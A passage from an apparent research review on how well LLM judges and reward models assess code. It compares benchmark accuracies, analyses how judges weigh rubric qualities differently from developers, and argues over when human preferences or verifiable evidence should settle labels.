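|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B | 88.8% | 61.3% | 66.4% | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 67.1% | 77.2% | 75.5% | 78.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3% | 64.6% | 71.6% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
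| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7% | 57.9% | 40.5% | 46.4% | 49.6% |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3% | 85.0% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 94.6% |

Athene-RM-70B has the best speed score of any existing model in the comparison, but it is wrong on a third of the pairs. Themis-RM-32B does far better, though its exposure to the commit pipeline may have raised its score.

This is the reverse of the 2024 results, in which models were worst at correctness. The benchmarks use different pairs, and CodePrefBench also specifies which criterion the judge should use, whereas a conventional reward model gives one score for overall quality. Training matters as well, and skill at finding bugs evidently does not carry over to judging speed. When Paul and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model only on correctness pairs, it scored 90.3 per cent on correctness but 58.8 per cent on speed. Training the same model only on speed pairs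 gave 74.9 per cent on correctness and 82.7 per cent on speed.

The July 2026 version of Jiang and colleagues' paper still covers only 26 judges, and the best evidence on newer models comes from related tests. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) tests whether models notice faults in refactorings, which are changes meant to tidy code without altering what it does. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 225 of 226 as faulty, whereas GPT-4-turbo, the best judge in Crupi and colleagues' study, approved half of the wrong implementations it saw. But all 226 refactorings were faulty, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

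False alarms in code review can break working programs. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote programs for 116 tasks and reviewed each other's work. GPT-5.5's drafts passed the tests on 71.6 per cent of the tasks, and Claude's review raised this to 89.7 per cent. Claude's own drafts passed on 91.4 per cent, but after GPT-5.5's review only 82.8 per cent passed, a net loss of ten working programs. A strong model's disagreement with the tests is therefore a reason to recheck a label, but not enough to change it.

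Recent models still often fail to predict people's choices. In *3DCodeBench* (2026), people vote between two Python programs that build three-dimensional objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 64.7 per cent of the votes when given images of the results. The best score from the code alone was 56.9 per cent, by Gemini 3 Flash. Voters seem to have picked a winner in about 84 per cent of the pairs, so a judge that chose one of the two programs at random would match about 42 per cent of the votes.

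Other studies report much closer agreement. *WebCompass* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.5's judgements of 200 samples of web code with human judgements and finds correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. A correlation this high can still hide a serious weakness. Suppose half of the web pages are broken, people give broken pages an average score of 2 and working pages an average of 8, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1. A judge that can tell only whether a page is broken would have a correlation of 0.95 with the human scores, but it would be useless for choosing between two working pages.

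*FLOWSTEP* (2026) compares model judges with the level of agreement between people instead of with a perfect score. The judges assess individual steps in automated software workflows, and the paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. The best model reached 0.70, about 0.12 below the agreement between people.

*DevBench* (2026) chose Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate how relevant and helpful code completions are, partly because it had scored 74.7 per cent on CodeJudgeBench, which covers only correctness. *DevBench* also compared the model's ratings with human scores for 450 completions, and this comparison is much more relevant evidence of how well the model rates relevance and helpfulness. The correlation was 0.81, with large disagreements in 11 per cent of cases.

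### What developers and judges value

A judge that scores well on measured criteria may not be good at predicting developers' preferences. In CodePrefBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 81.2 per cent on the three measured criteria and the small Mistral Nemo averaged 68.0 per cent. On the developer set, Claude scored 64.8 per cent and Nemo 66.2 per cent, a difference of only two pairs.

Mittal and colleagues designed TRACE to find out which qualities explain such disagreements. For each setting (code completion, chat and instructed edits), the method works as follows:

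1. GPT-4o reads batches of pairs and describes how the two candidates differ. Three engineers also explain their preferences on 30 pairs.
2. A language model combines these descriptions into ten rubric items, such as "explicitness and clarity".
3. GPT-5.1 compares the candidates in every pair on each item, in both orders. If its verdict changes with the order, the item counts as equal for that pair.
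4. The researchers fit one logistic regression to the developers' choices and another to each judge's, using the same item scores.

If s₁ to s₁₀ are the item scores, with 1 meaning that A is better, −1 that B is better and 0 that they are equal, the regression has the form

P(choosing A) = σ(β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₁₀s₁₀)

where σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry formula. Each weight β measures how strongly an item goes with being chosen when the other items stay the same. Suppose that the developers' weight for clarity is 0.5. If A is clearer and the candidates are otherwise equal, developers choose A 62 per cent of the time. A judge whose weight is 0.58 lower, as GPT-5 mini's is in code completion, chooses A only 48 per cent of the time.

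The formula above has no constant term for a general preference for A or B. If it had one, the researchers would have to randomise the order within each pair before fitting the formula to the developers' completion choices. Otherwise the fit would fail, because the preferred completion is always second and the constant alone would explain every choice.

Mittal and colleagues count a difference as significant for a particular judge if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the judge's weight excludes the developers' weight. These are the main differences:

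| Setting | Rubric item | Judge's weight compared with developers' | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Explicitness and clarity | 0.50 to 0.92 lower | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Skywork Critic, GRM-Gemma-2B, Prometheus 2 |
| Completion | Functional and logical alignment | 0.52 to 0.69 higher | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GRM-Gemma-2B, PairRM |
| Chat | Code explanation and clarity | 0.28 to 0.36 higher | GPT-5, GPT-4o, o3-mini, Skywork Critic |
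| Chat | Domain-specific detail and technical creativity | 0.63 to 0.74 lower | GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Prometheus 2 |
| Edits | Explicitness and clarity | 0.43 to 0.53 lower | DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3.1-70B |
| Edits | Explicitness and clarity | 0.49 higher | Skywork Critic |

In code completion, judges seem to favour what they can check in the code itself, such as whether its logic is consistent. Mittal and colleagues suggest that clarity depends more on context that only the developer knows, such as a team's conventions. In chat, developers preferred solutions that fitted their particular problem and cared less about explanations. For edits, the researchers think judges mainly check whether the code makes the requested change, while developers also want the code to become clearer. The evidence on edits is mixed, though, since Skywork Critic gave clarity more weight than developers did.

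The individual differences are less certain because GPT-5.1 assigns the item scores by reading the code, so the "functional alignment" score depends on how GPT-5.1 interprets the term. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were the only general-purpose judges that gave this item significantly more weight than developers did, and this may be because models from the same family judge code similarly.

The statistical test is also too lenient. It treats the developers' weights as exact, although they are estimated from about 500 choices per setting. Comparing 13 judges on 30 rubric items gives 390 comparisons, of which 35 are significant. Even a proper test at the 5 per cent level would produce about 20 by chance. Agreement among several judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because every judge is compared with the same estimate of the developers' weight for an item. If that estimate is too high, many judges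 will appear to undervalue the item.

### Is human judgement the standard?

Some disagreements between a developer and a label raise the question of whether the developer can be wrong at all. The argument that human judgement is the standard runs as follows:

1. One program is better than another if it better serves the person who needs it.
2. That person knows purposes and constraints that the tests do not contain.
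3. Tests and other measurements matter only because people want the qualities they measure.
4. So when a measurement conflicts with the person's considered choice, the label should follow the choice.

The argument is most convincing for requests that no test captures, such as making a web page less boring. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) points out that running a program can show whether it works, but that people also care about readability, maintainability and the user interface. If the user of a page prefers one design, no further fact could prove her wrong.

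But the premises show only that people have the final say about what they want, not that they can always tell which program provides it. A developer who asks for a count of lower-case letters and picks a program that also counts capitals probably hasn't decided that she wants capitals. We can find out by showing her an input on which the program gives the wrong count and asking again. If she changes her mind, her first choice was a mistake. If she doesn't, she hadn't asked for what she wanted. The argument needs the word "considered" to exclude such mistakes, so it hardly applies to a vote cast after seven seconds in a code editor.

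The opposing argument treats human judgement as one fallible oracle:

1. Some facts about a program, such as its output for a given input, do not depend on anyone's opinion.
2. Developers sometimes get these facts wrong, even when they all agree.
3. For some criteria, another method gets them right more often.
4. So for those criteria, the label should come from the more reliable method.

The lower-case and `ps` examples support the second premise. Research on labelling text gives a more general reason not to treat agreement with people as proof of quality. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), an expert reviewed labels by people and by language models without knowing who had assigned them. The people and the models seldom agreed on the label "inquiry and deep questions", and the expert endorsed 65 per cent of the models' uses of it and 23 per cent of the people's.

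We can call developers wrong only by trusting some other oracle, which may itself be wrong. If an analyser flags a harmless line, the developers who call the two programs equally secure are right. If a speed label depends on an unstated input, a developer who assumed a different one has not made a mistake.

There is good reason not to trust labels blindly, but a program's correctness, security and performance are not matters of opinion. Someone can look for an input on which the program fails, find an attack that works, or measure its performance on the intended data. Anyone can repeat such a demonstration, so it doesn't matter whether a developer, a tool or a model suggested it. Readability is different because a formula for it is useful only if it predicts how well people understand the code. A developer can still misjudge how readable a program will be for her colleagues, but the evidence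 that she is wrong will be how well they understand it.

Both arguments are therefore right about some criteria. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) divides criteria by whether a verifiable best solution exists. It puts correctness, security and "code smells" (signs of poor structure) in the verifiable group, and efficiency, complexity and conciseness in the other. For a preference benchmark, speed belongs in the verifiable group, because the label only has to record which of two programs is faster, even if we never learn the fastest possible program for the task. Poor structure is partly a matter of opinion, although a tool can detect some signs of it.

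A better division for pairs separates what evidence can settle from what people have to decide:

| Criterion | What can settle a disputed label | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | An input on which only one program is right | What the instruction requires |
| Speed and memory use | Measurements on stated inputs | Which inputs matter, and how big a difference is worth having |
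| Security | A working attack or a specialist's analysis | Which threats matter |
| Readability | Several developers who try to understand or change the code | Who needs to be able to read it |
| Overall preference | The user's choice after trying both programs | How to weigh all the other qualities |

Even when the requirements are clear, people can misjudge code's correctness, speed, memory use and security. For readability and overall preference, human judgement is the standard, but a single hurried vote may measure it poorly, and a vague question makes the measurement worse. Crupi and colleagues rejected an older collection of ratings of code summaries because the raters' agreement on content was only about 0.2 by Krippendorff's alpha. In their new ratings, collected with detailed guidelines, it was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python. The summaries and raters were also different, so the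 guidelines may not account for all of the improvement, but the low agreement in the older collection was probably not just a difference in taste.

Language models can help find disputed labels, but a vote among models is a poor way to settle them. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) used several models to classify the reasons for software changes. Their labels differed on about one change in six, and on those changes the majority label was right only about half the time. The models also shared many errors, so even a unanimous label could be wrong. When a correctness label is disputed, asking the models for an input that breaks one of the programs is more useful, because anyone can then run both programs on it and check.
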